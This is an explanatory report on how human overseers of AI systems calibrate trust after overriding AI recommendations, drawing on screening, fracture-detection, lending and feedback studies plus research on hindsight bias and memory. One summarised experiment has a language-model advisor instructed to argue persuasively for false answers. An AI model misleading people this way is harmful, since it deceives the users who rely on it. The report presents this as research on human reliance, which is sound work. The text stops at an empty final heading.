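# How people adjust their trust in AI after overriding its recommendations

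## What is an override, and what would well-calibrated trust look like after one?

An override is a decision by a person overseeing an AI system to depart from its recommendation, while an acceptance is a decision to follow it. Overseers face this choice wherever an organisation uses software to advise but leaves the final decision to a human, as hospitals, courts and parole boards do. What overseers later learn about their decision, and how they remember it, can affect how readily they follow the system the next time. Few researchers have tested memory for overrides directly, so most of what we can say about the aftermath of an override comes from combining the large literature on when people follow AI advice with older research on memory and regret that does not involve AI.

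In German breast screening, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and if either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI-supported viewer. The software tags examinations as "normal" if the model rates them as highly unsuspicious, and radiologists can see the tag in the worklist before they start reading. If the model rates an examination as highly suspicious, the radiologist first reads it without AI advice. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls the case unsuspicious. It marks the suspect region, and the radiologist must accept or reject it.

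This one job includes both arrangements that researchers study. The "normal" tag is part of an AI-first workflow, in which the overseer sees the recommendation before judging. The alert is part of a human-first workflow, in which the overseer judges alone and then sees the recommendation. Among 260,739 examinations in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those acceptances led to a cancer diagnosis. The 1,156 alerts they did not accept were overrides. Overrides of the "normal" tag are harder to count. Despite the tag, 8,032 examinations went to the consensus conference, and 20 of them ended in a cancer diagnosis. But in more than half of the AI group only one of the two radiologists was using the viewer, so the doubt may often have come from a colleague who never saw the tag. People also learn little about a rejected alert if the woman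 has no further tests, a problem that affects overrides in many jobs.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable behaviour, and points out that the two can differ. A person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may rate it highly merely because it tends to agree with them. For studying overrides, it is more useful to define trust narrowly, as the overseer's belief about how likely the AI is to be right. Reliance is then how often, or how far, the overseer's decisions follow the AI. Unlike a willingness, this belief can be mistaken. It also does not determine reliance by itself, since a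 radiologist who believes the AI is right nine times in ten will still override it when she is more than 90% sure of her own reading.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's actual accuracy on the kind of case at hand. The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Muir, which says a supervisor must "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes Muir and describes a hypothetical examiner at a parole hearing who favours release while the AI recommends refusal. Knowing that the system scored 99% in testing does not help her much, because she still cannot tell whether this prisoner is the one case in a hundred that the system gets wrong, or whether he resembles the people in the test data at all. A kind of case can be defined so narrowly that it contains only one case, but an overseer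 who is about to override has an obvious kind to start from, the cases in which she and the AI disagree.

### One hundred cases

Suppose that an overseer works through 100 yes-or-no cases in an AI-first workflow. The numbers are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 68 | 12 (missed overrides) | 80 |
| Overseer overrides | 12 (wrong overrides) | 8 (right overrides) | 20 |
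| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A wrong override is the rejection of a correct recommendation, and a missed override is the acceptance of an incorrect one. Each question has only two answers, so the overseer is right whenever she overrides an incorrect recommendation, and the pair gets 68 + 8 = 76 cases right. That is four fewer than the AI would have got right alone, because her overrides corrected eight wrong answers but changed twelve right ones to wrong.

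The top row of the table doesn't affect that comparison, because the pair's answer is the AI's answer in all 80 accepted cases. Let *d* be the share of cases that the overseer overrides and *q* the AI's accuracy on those cases. The pair's accuracy minus the AI's accuracy is then *d*(1 − 2*q*), here 0.2 × (1 − 1.2), or minus four percentage points. Overriding raises accuracy when *q* is below one half and lowers it when *q* is above one half, whatever the AI's overall accuracy.

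Suppose instead that the AI is still 80% accurate overall, but is right in 74 of the 80 accepted cases and only 6 of the 20 overridden ones. Together, the overseer and the AI now get 74 + 14 = 88 cases right, and she should keep overriding as before. If she knew only that the AI was 80% accurate, she could not tell which situation she was in. In the original example, the 80% is an average of 85% on the cases she accepts and 60% on the cases she disputes, and the 60% figure is the one that applies to her next override.

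The threshold of one half assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful, but in screening a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. With *q* at 60%, overriding a "normal" verdict is still worthwhile if a right override does more than one and a half times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The AI's overall accuracy also becomes informative when the overseer can compare it with her own, because when two judges of yes-or-no questions disagree, the more accurate one is right more often than not. But this comparison requires her accuracy when working alone, which an AI-first workflow never records, and the result applies to all their disagreements taken together, not to the subset in which she chooses to override.

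Hospital data show how far the two accuracies can diverge. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared a fracture-detection system with the final reports of radiologists who could consult it if they wished. Over 1,143 cases the AI alone was right in 94.1% and the radiologists in 93.4%. They differed in 144 cases, and the published totals imply that the AI was right in 76 of those, or 53%. A system with near-expert accuracy was thus little better than a coin toss exactly where its advice would have changed something. (Nobody recorded when the radiologists actually looked at the AI's output, so not every one of the 144 was an override.)

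The AI's accuracy in disputed cases also depends on who is disagreeing with it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read the same 500 mammograms. The AI was right in about 55% of the readings where consultants disagreed with it, 63% where senior residents did, and 67% where junior residents did. A trainee therefore has reason to defer to the same system more than her supervisor does. These percentages would not carry over to ordinary screening, because the researchers chose a set in which half of the women had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in the German programme.

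In some settings, overseers are usually right when they disagree with the AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI's reading of X-rays of children with brittle bones, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. A majority of experts is more likely to be right than one reader on a night shift, and the condition is rare and looks unusual on X-rays. Still, an overseer in that clinic who concluded from the invented example that they should defer to the AI in every dispute would do a good deal of harm.

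Well-calibrated trust should change only slightly after a single override. If the overseer in the example learns that her next override was wrong, the AI's record on disputed cases rises from 12 out of 20 (60%) to 13 out of 21 (62%). If she was right, it falls to 57%. The estimate stays above 50% either way, so she has no reason to change her policy immediately. Twenty cases are also a weak basis for a policy. A conventional 95% interval around 12 out of 20 runs from roughly 40% to 80%, so she cannot yet rule out that her overrides do more good than harm. For now, she should add the outcome to her record. If the case taught her something specific, such as that the AI mistakes a harmless extra bone in the ankle for a fracture, she may reasonably adjust her trust more for similar cases and not at all for the rest.

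### Two meanings of "commission"

The literature has several names for the two errors in the table, and one of them, "commission", can refer to either one. In automation research, as Liu and Gao (2026) summarise it in *Trusting the Tool*, people commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Psychologists who study regret instead classify errors by whether the person acted or refrained from acting. If following the recommendation is the default, then overriding it is the act, and a wrong override is an error of commission. Anyone who applied a finding that people regret commissions more than omissions to the automation researchers' "commissions" would therefore get the prediction backwards.

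Even within automation research, the distinction between errors of commission and omission does not fit the table neatly. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false alert has made an error of commission. If she misses a tumour in an examination that the software tagged "normal", she has made an error of omission because the aid did not flag the tumour, but one could equally say that she followed incorrect advice. Both mistakes are missed overrides. Researchers on reliance use the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" instead. These correspond reasonably well to missed and wrong overrides, but they suggest a lasting tendency when there may be only a single mistake. From here on, this report uses "wrong override" and "missed override" because they describe what the person did and whether the recommendation was right.

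### How selective are overrides?

An overseer who overrode at random would dispute right and wrong recommendations equally often. The overseer in the invented example does better, overriding 12 of the 80 right recommendations (15%) and 8 of the 20 wrong ones (40%). But an AI-first record makes her judgment look better or worse than it is, and nobody can check which, because it does not show how many of the 80 recommendations she accepted were accepted out of deference and how many matched what she would have decided alone.

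Human-first experiments remove this obscurity, which is why 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review used them. The first answer is on file, so the researcher can look only at the cases in which the AI contradicted it. Four things can then happen, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives them names. If the AI is wrong, the person may keep a right answer (correct self-reliance) or abandon it (over-reliance). If the AI is right, the person may adopt its answer (correct AI reliance) or cling to a wrong one (incorrect self-reliance, which is a wrong override). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns these counts into two fractions:

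- relative AI reliance: switches to a right AI answer, divided by all disagreements in which the AI was right;
- relative self-reliance: right first answers kept, divided by all disagreements in which the AI was wrong.

Neither fraction is very informative on its own. A person who never changes her mind scores 100% on the second and zero on the first. Selectivity shows in the gap between how often people switch when the AI is right and how often they switch when it is wrong.

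Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured that gap. Their 283 online participants each looked at the records of 15 Portuguese university students (grades, credits, family background, tuition debts) and predicted who would finish and who would drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, in most conditions with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% in the end. When the AI contradicted them, they overrode it and kept their own answer 52% of the time if it was right and 66% of the time if it was wrong, which is only slightly better than chance.

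The explanations mostly made people more compliant. A written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about six and a half compared with no explanation. Among participants without experience of AI, those who read such explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they overrode wrong advice barely more often than right advice. Experienced participants who saw the same kind of text switched 51% and 37% of the time. This analysis was exploratory. Spillner and colleagues had set out to study something else and turned to it after 87% of the participants given an attention check hidden in an explanation failed it. The breakdown by experience is descriptive, and the test behind the 48% and 34% treats each person's repeated decisions as though they came from different people. The participants were also laypeople who never learned whether an answer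 was correct, so the figures only describe overrides made without feedback.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled a larger body of data, with more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks from skin cancer to fake news. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Spillner's participants switched to the AI's answer much more often, but the gap there was also 14 percentage points. The pooled figures imply about 14 wrong overrides and 10 right ones in every 100 cases, which is not far from the invented overseer's 12 and 8.

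The workflow may partly explain the stubbornness. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. They suggest that asking for a first answer may prevent missed overrides but lead to more wrong ones. Berger and colleagues had a second person, who had seen neither the AI's answer nor the first person's, settle the same kind of disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, twice the rate at which the original judges had switched to its answer, but also in 53% of those in which it was wrong. Because right recommendations were much more common than wrong ones, letting someone with no first answer to defend decide beat ordinary advice-taking by about four and a half percentage points.

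## What can an overseer find out about an override afterwards?

An overseer can learn from an override only if someone establishes the right answer. When a later test settles a yes-or-no diagnosis, the result shows whether the overseer or the AI was right. If a radiologist sees no fracture, the AI reports one and a CT scan shows a break, her override was wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, the overseer's mistake doesn't prove the AI right. A doctor who rejects the AI's suggestion of pneumonia in favour of heart failure, and later finds a clot in the patient's lung, learns only that both were wrong. Many decisions never get such a result, because the overseer's decision determines whether there will be an outcome to check.

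### Outcomes that the decision hides

A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only if she releases him on bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning a "label" is the recorded right answer for a case, and here labels exist only for released defendants. Those defendants are not a random sample, so researchers cannot simply use them to test whether an algorithm would predict better than the judge. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as data coming from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve. A closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to a 1983 paper. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive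 test, estimates of the first test's accuracy can be badly off.

This research is about evaluating algorithms, but an overseer trying to learn from her own cases has the same problem. Suppose the 100 invented cases from the previous section are loan applications, and the AI recommends granting every one. The overseer grants 80 loans and refuses the other 20 applicants. Of the 80 loans, 68 are repaid, so she sees that the AI was right in 85% of the cases where she followed it. She never learns that 12 of the 20 applicants she refused would have repaid, so she can't tell those 12 wrong overrides from the 8 right ones.

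The 85% is accurate for the loans she granted, but it doesn't measure how good her overrides are. In the alternative version of the example, where she did well to override the AI, she would see that the AI was right in 74 of 80 accepted cases, or 92.5%. The AI would therefore look more accurate to her in the version where she should keep overriding it.

Now suppose the AI had recommended refusing all 100 applications, with the original numbers. Accepting a recommendation leaves no loan to observe, so the overseer can find out whether an applicant repays only by overriding the AI and lending the money.

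| The AI recommends | Outcomes the overseer sees | AI's accuracy in those cases | Mistakes she cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting all 100 loans | The 80 acceptances | 85% | 12 wrong overrides |
| Refusing all 100 loans | The 20 overrides | 60% | 12 missed overrides |

In the second row, she gets the figure she needs because she sees the outcomes of her overrides. The result of an override is therefore visible when it leads to action, but usually not when it leads to inaction. Further tests could show who was right when the German radiologists recalled a woman despite a "normal" tag, but often not when they rejected an alert. An overseer with a mixed caseload will see some of her overrides go wrong when they lead to action but none when they lead to inaction, and she could easily conclude that inaction is safe.

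The lender in the first row cannot tell how many of the 20 applicants she refused the AI was wrong about. It could be all or none of them, so the AI's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Her overrides may have made the pair up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, or up to 20 points less accurate. Another thousand cases of the same kind would not narrow that range, because she still would not learn whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

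People may fill such a gap with a guess. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three experiments, none involving AI, in which participants saw outcomes only after certain decisions or only for certain results. The data supported the hypothesis that people store a missing outcome as whichever one they think most likely. An overseer who refuses a loan against the AI's advice usually thinks that the applicant would have defaulted, so she may remember the refusal as a loss avoided. If she does this for all 20 refusals, she will remember the AI as right in 68 cases out of 100 and herself as right in 88, when the true figures are 80 and 76. She would then underrate the AI by twelve points, whereas ignoring the unseen cases would lead her to overrate it by five.

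That is an extrapolation, and there is evidence against it. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that selective and biased feedback did not impair people's later performance, even though what they had learned was partly reconstructed from general knowledge of the task. Filling in missing outcomes this way works well enough when that knowledge is sound. A lender who knows from another source that half of the applicants she refuses would have repaid can make a fair guess about the outcomes she doesn't see. But when she overrides a recommendation, another source of information has contradicted her judgment, so she has the least reason to treat her own guess as the missing outcome.

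Researchers can solve part of the problem by comparing decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since they provide the most outcomes to study. The algorithm removes those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. This requires lenient and strict judges to see similar defendants. An overseer who overrides a certain kind of recommendation could apply the idea informally by asking what happened when a more trusting colleague accepted one.

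Neither approach helps if all her colleagues would have overridden too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard statistical corrections assume every case has some chance of having its outcome observed, which is rarely reasonable when experts all find the same cases easy. A whole department could be wrong to override one type of recommendation and never see a case that would reveal the mistake.

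### What people learn when someone marks every answer

The loan and bail cases don't show what people would do with complete feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments on reliance on AI, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In most conditions, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. In the first four discussions, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant's first answer. After each discussion, participants answered the question again, and those in the feedback conditions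 then learned the correct answer.

In this human-first workflow, participants accepted the assistant's recommendation if they switched to its answer and overrode it if they kept their original answer. The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the assistant's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Experiment | Feedback? | Assistant had been 100% right | 50% right | 0% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
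| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students), conversations only | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations only | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults), AI advisor only | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people relied more on the assistant when its record was better. Without it, they were as willing to follow an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to the feedback conditions, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times. The gap between 48% and 38% in its no-feedback row could easily have arisen by chance, so it doesn't show that bad assistants are more persuasive.

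The percentages from the third experiment are lower because participants were harder to persuade on the final question. In the first two experiments, the final question was one they had been unsure about, with an average confidence of about 20%. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Everyone it persuaded therefore made a missed override. The 67% who followed the previously reliable assistant gave up a correct answer because they had learned from its record. This was understandable, since it had been right in all four cases they could check. But while they could learn from such feedback how reliable the assistant had been, it did not help them recognise the case in which it was wrong.

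Even a clear record of errors did not always stop people from following the assistant. In the first experiment, one assistant had never been right, and people rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet they still followed it 61% of the time. They had been unsure of their own answers from the start, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The assistant's influence therefore accounts for only part of the 61%, but it persisted after four marked errors.

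Participants who got no feedback often resisted the assistant's false arguments in the early discussions, where they were mostly confident. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the assistant won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the false one, so many participants correctly overrode a wrong recommendation. Yet on the last question, those who had met only false arguments relied on the assistant about as much as the others did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. These comparisons were exploratory, but they imply that a correct override may do little to change later reliance unless someone confirms that it was correct.

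People's opinions of the assistant reflected its accuracy slightly better than their behaviour did. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. An organisation that surveyed its staff about the system might find a reasonable spread of opinion and wrongly infer that they were adjusting their decisions to match.

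The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones and gave everyone feedback. Some of the 386 participants played the human advisors, which left 263 final decisions to analyse. A good record made a large difference to the AI's influence (90% against 55%) but almost none to the human advisors' influence (51% against 45%). The human advisors often had to defend answers they did not understand, and a poor explanation may have cancelled the benefit of being right. People followed the AI at a high rate from the first question, before it had any record, and then relied on it less if the feedback was bad. This suggests that without feedback, people will keep whatever level of trust they had in a new system at the start.

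An experiment on a different task supports the same conclusion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) (DGP means "data-generating process") studied how people revise their beliefs after recommendations from an opaque algorithm. Participants got no explicit feedback, and in the aggregate they showed no learning over time.

These results may not apply directly to a hospital or a bank. The participants had five short conversations in a single session, with no money at stake for being right. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used an older online sample but had no condition without feedback. The assistants were also unusual, since ordinary software isn't designed to defend a falsehood as persuasively as possible.

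People who never learn the right answer can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them, but how much this tells them depends on their own accuracy. If a person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). A person who is right 80% of the time will therefore agree with a perfect AI in 80% of cases and with one that guesses at random in 50%. For someone who is right only half the time, the formula gives 50% whatever the AI's accuracy. Earlier experiments, mostly with human advisors, had found that people could sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. Jones and colleagues removed one of the ways people did this by choosing the early questions so that participants had been wrong on exactly half of them, and having the assistant agree with them exactly half the time. A competent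 overseer in a real job has more information than these participants had, although she may also come to trust a system that merely shares her mistakes.

### What physicians learned from recoveries

Feedback in those experiments was about as clear as it can be. Medical outcomes are seldom that clear, even when the doctor sees every one, because a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested how well physicians learn from such outcomes. They recruited 105 doctors online for one experiment and 118 for another, with an average of 13 years' experience in the first group and 11 in the second. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels that the instructions attributed to an AI classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each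 patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The "highly sensitive" label was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not. The doctors had enough outcomes to notice this, but they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The researchers put the correct answer at 50 for both, which is the 70% recovery rate with the drug minus the 20% rate without it.

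In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues asked the doctors to rate the AI's reliability only once, after the last patient in the first experiment. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Without an earlier rating, it is impossible to tell whether contrary evidence from 60 patients had lowered it. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the label more closely than the others.

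This is not quite an experiment on overrides, because the AI did not recommend whether to treat. But a doctor who withheld a useful drug because of a false label made much the same mistake as one who accepts a wrong recommendation, and she made it in an AI-first workflow.

The doctors also produced evidence that seemed to support the label when they followed it. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A doctor who roughly counted recoveries by label would think the AI was right, although the whole difference came from her own prescriptions. To notice this, she had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

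Even then, each doctor had little evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, when the true recovery rates are identical, the observed rates will still differ by 15 percentage points or more by chance over a quarter of the time. A careful doctor who made the right comparison could reasonably have kept some faith in the label. Chance does not explain the average result, because it would favour the label for some of the 105 doctors and count against it for others, and would largely cancel out. But a sensible person who expected the label to be accurate would also lean towards it after so little evidence. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. Their instructions did not state whether anyone had validated the AI, the disease was new to everyone, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they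 have strong reason not to.

This defence is much weaker for the second experiment. The average doctor there left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would have recovered. That is not enough to rule out a small benefit from the drug, but it is hard to reconcile with an effectiveness of 68. The doctors may have given too little weight to untreated patients, a common mistake when people judge whether a treatment works. Some may also have read the question differently from the researchers. A doctor who took "effectiveness" to mean how often patients on the drug get better would have answered about 70, because 70% of treated patients recovered, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were 70 and 68. That reading would make the belief in the drug less alarming, but it would not explain why the ratings for the two groups differed by about 20 points in each experiment.

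### Why feedback worked in one study and not the other

The form of the feedback is a more likely explanation for the doctors' results than their medical training, since the same research group had already found the same pattern in anonymous internet users. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, participants learned after each question whether the assistant's answer was right, so they only needed to remember how often it had been wrong. In the physicians' task, no single patient could show that the label was false, because "lowly sensitive" patients sometimes recover even if the label is accurate. The doctors could detect the error only by comparing several rates, which they had to keep in their heads over 60 cases while also deciding whom to treat.

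By a rough calculation, one answer marked wrong can be stronger evidence than the outcomes of 17 patients. Suppose someone is undecided between two views of an assistant: that it is right nine times in ten, or only once in ten. One answer marked wrong favours the second view by nine to one, and four in a row favour it by more than 6,000 to one. Now suppose a doctor is undecided about whether the label is meaningless or accurate. If it is meaningless, 70% of the "lowly sensitive" patients she treats will recover. If it is accurate, say 50% will. Each recovery favours the view that the label is meaningless by only 1.4 to one, and each failure to recover counts against that view. After 17 such patients, the number the average doctor treated in the first experiment, the odds would typically be about four to one that the label was meaningless.

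The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Jones's participants committed to an answer before they heard from the assistant, while the doctors saw the label first. An assistant that was always wrong was also a much more obvious failure than a label that made no difference. Vinas and colleagues had no group that received explicit marks and no group that saw the patients without a label, so their experiments cannot show what would have helped. The obvious test would be to give doctors the same 60 patients and show half of the doctors a running table of recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label. The difficulty would lie in making the comparison if those doctors stopped following the label, and in believing it if they didn't.

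A running table would still work only if the doctor had tried both options in both groups. If she treated every "highly sensitive" patient and none of the others, two cells would be empty, and she could not calculate what belonged in them. To find out whether the label was any good, she would have to act against it in some cases where she had no reason to think it wrong. Those overrides would have benefited her patients in the first experiment, but in the second they would have meant giving more people a useless drug. She could not have known beforehand which experiment she was in.

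## How well do people remember their own decisions once they know the outcome?

The doctors in the drug experiment had to remember what they had prescribed as well as who had recovered. Any overseer who learns from outcomes must likewise remember their own decisions. If a radiologist overrides an AI to rule out a fracture and a CT scan later shows one, she can learn much about the AI only if she remembers that she overrode it and how sure she was at the time. If she was 60% sure, she should expect to be wrong in four out of ten such cases, so she learns little from one more mistake. She has more reason to rethink how she reads X-rays or how far she trusts the AI if she was 95% sure.

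Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how learning an outcome changes people's memory of what they thought beforehand. The studies of hindsight and of remembered choices discussed here involve no AI advice. Two recent experiments involve AI, but their participants had no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Three parts of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, review the evidence that events seem more predictable once people know they have happened. In their example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president. After he wins, the voter estimates that his chances that August were 80% or more. Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into distorted memory, a sense of inevitability and a belief in one's own foresight.

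Distorted memory concerns what the person judged at the time. The radiologist was 90% sure that there was no fracture, but she remembers being 70% sure, or even remembers reporting one. Researchers can detect this only if they have a record of her original answer. A sense of inevitability concerns the world, as when she now thinks that anyone who fell that far was bound to break something. Belief in her own foresight concerns her abilities, as when she thinks she knew the bone was broken. She can believe this even while remembering that she wrote "no fracture", by telling herself that she had a bad feeling about the X-ray but was too rushed to act on it.

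The three also have different causes. Roese and Vohs attribute distorted memory mainly to people automatically connecting new information with what they already know, which strengthens whatever fits the outcome. They attribute the sense of inevitability to building a causal story, and belief in one's own foresight partly to how easily the outcome now makes sense and partly to a wish to see the world as orderly and to avoid blame. They acknowledge that the evidence for separating the three is still sparse.

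People who were confident in an override should be surprised to learn that it was wrong, and surprise can increase hindsight bias if they then find an explanation that removes the surprise. Some AI systems provide such an explanation. For example, a radiologist who rejects an alert from the German mammography viewer and later learns that the woman had cancer can look again at the spot the software marked, and may find it hard to believe that the spot ever looked harmless.

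Hindsight bias could make an overseer trust an AI less whether her override was right or wrong. Suppose she overrides an AI that reported a fracture. If there was a fracture, it may seem obvious afterward, and she will give the AI little credit for finding it. If there was no fracture, that may seem obvious too, and the AI's mistake will seem worse. If she instead accepts a recommendation she should have overridden, she may later remember doubts she never had and conclude that she should act on her doubts more often. These are predictions from general research on hindsight bias. The loss of trust could be smaller after a wrong override if she blames herself for missing the fracture.

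Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new knowledge to guide future decisions, which is sensible, and using it to judge what someone could have known in the past. The radiologist should look harder for that type of fracture next time, but she would be wrong to think that she had practically seen it this time. Other people can make the same mistake when they decide whether to blame her.

### Forgetting wrong guesses within minutes

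In much of the hindsight research, participants recall a forecast or a probability. An override is a choice, and Sawa, Cremer and colleagues tested memory for choices directly in *I would not have done that*, which reports three online experiments with 500 participants in total. None of the participants received advice from an AI.

The first experiment, with 300 of the participants, used a grid of 36 squares. Players could see three or four black squares and had to uncover the others, which lay in clusters around the visible ones. They lost a point for each white square they touched. After four rounds, the researchers announced a bonus round in which players would see the first board again with all its black squares revealed. Players had to repeat their original guesses, including mistakes, in the original order. Those who managed it earned $2, and those who came close earned $1. Before starting,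 everyone had to pass a test showing that they understood the aim.

Players touched an average of 13.8 white squares in the first round but only 8.6 when they tried to repeat it. The typical player had finished the first round just over two minutes earlier. A separate group of 49 people estimated their misses before replaying the board. Their average estimate was 7.3, when the true average was 12.5, so impatience does not explain why players touched fewer white squares in the replay.

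Players were partly aware of this. When the researchers asked them to compare the two rounds, 60% said they had touched fewer white squares in the replay. But those who thought they had matched their original number had touched about five fewer.

Half of the players had also learned to use symmetry to find the black squares, because all their boards after the first round were symmetrical. Sawa and colleagues expected these players to remember the first round as though they had already known this trick, and so to recall fewer misses than the others. They recalled 8.3 misses and the others recalled 8.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

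In the grid game, forgetting mistakes looks the same as forgetting actions in general. A good round took fewer clicks than a bad one, so a player who lost track of some clicks would seem to remember doing better than they did.

### Remembering a choice by making it again

The second experiment removed this problem by requiring exactly one choice per round. On each of 60 rounds, 100 new participants saw three boxes, each labelled with a word and the number of items inside, from one to five. One box held gems, worth a point each, and the other two held worthless stones. After choosing a box, participants saw what all three contained. After the 60 rounds, they went through the same sets of boxes again and earned points for picking the box they had picked the first time.

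Participants repeated 70% of the choices that had won gems and 63% of those that had won stones, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Their memory was therefore fairly good, and only slightly better for successes than for failures.

Even this small difference need not mean that people remember their successes better. If a player has forgotten her choice but has some idea where the gems were, she will tend to pick that box when asked. That matches her original choice only if she won, so she will seem to have remembered her successes better.

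The mistakes players made in the replay suggest that many did something of this kind, because their wrong answers tended to be choices that would have made sense. For each player, one position (left, middle or right) never contained gems. Players gradually learned to avoid it, but in the replay they avoided it from the beginning, as though they had known the rule all along. Sawa and colleagues also looked only at rounds in which players had won gems and then misremembered their choice. Neither of the two boxes they could wrongly claim to have chosen had held gems, but they picked the one in the always-empty position 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Players who misremembered a choice also favoured the box with the higher number about 65% of the time.

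The third experiment, with another 100 players and 50 rounds, tested whether people were deliberately overstating their successes. Before the replay, the researchers told players the hidden rule and marked in green the box that had held the gems. If players were overstating on purpose, knowing the answer would make it easier, and the bias should grow. If they were confusing what they had chosen with what they later learned, seeing the answer might help them tell the two apart.

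The gap between successes and failures stayed the same, at 69% against 62%. But players no longer replayed the game as if they had known the rule all along. They chose the always-empty position more often in early rounds than in later ones, as they really had. Sawa and colleagues take this as evidence that the distortion is unconscious. The argument is stronger for the hidden rule than for the gap, which should have shrunk if seeing the answers had helped players correct it. Players also rated their confidence this time, and were slightly more confident when they correctly remembered a success (64 out of 100) than a failure (59).

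Sawa and colleagues conclude that people reconstruct their past decisions from what they remember deciding, what they believe they would have decided, and what they would decide now. Deciding again is an efficient way to fill a gap in memory as long as the person's way of deciding has not changed, but it fails when they have learned something since the original decision.

If overseers do the same, they will remember their past decisions as more consistent with their current trust in the AI than they were. A radiologist who has come to trust the system over a year would remember accepting recommendations that she overrode. A colleague who has lost trust in it would remember overriding more often than he did. Both would underestimate how much their trust had changed, and would tell a manager who asked that they had always felt this way. Nobody has tested this prediction with AI advice.

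### Twenty overrides from memory

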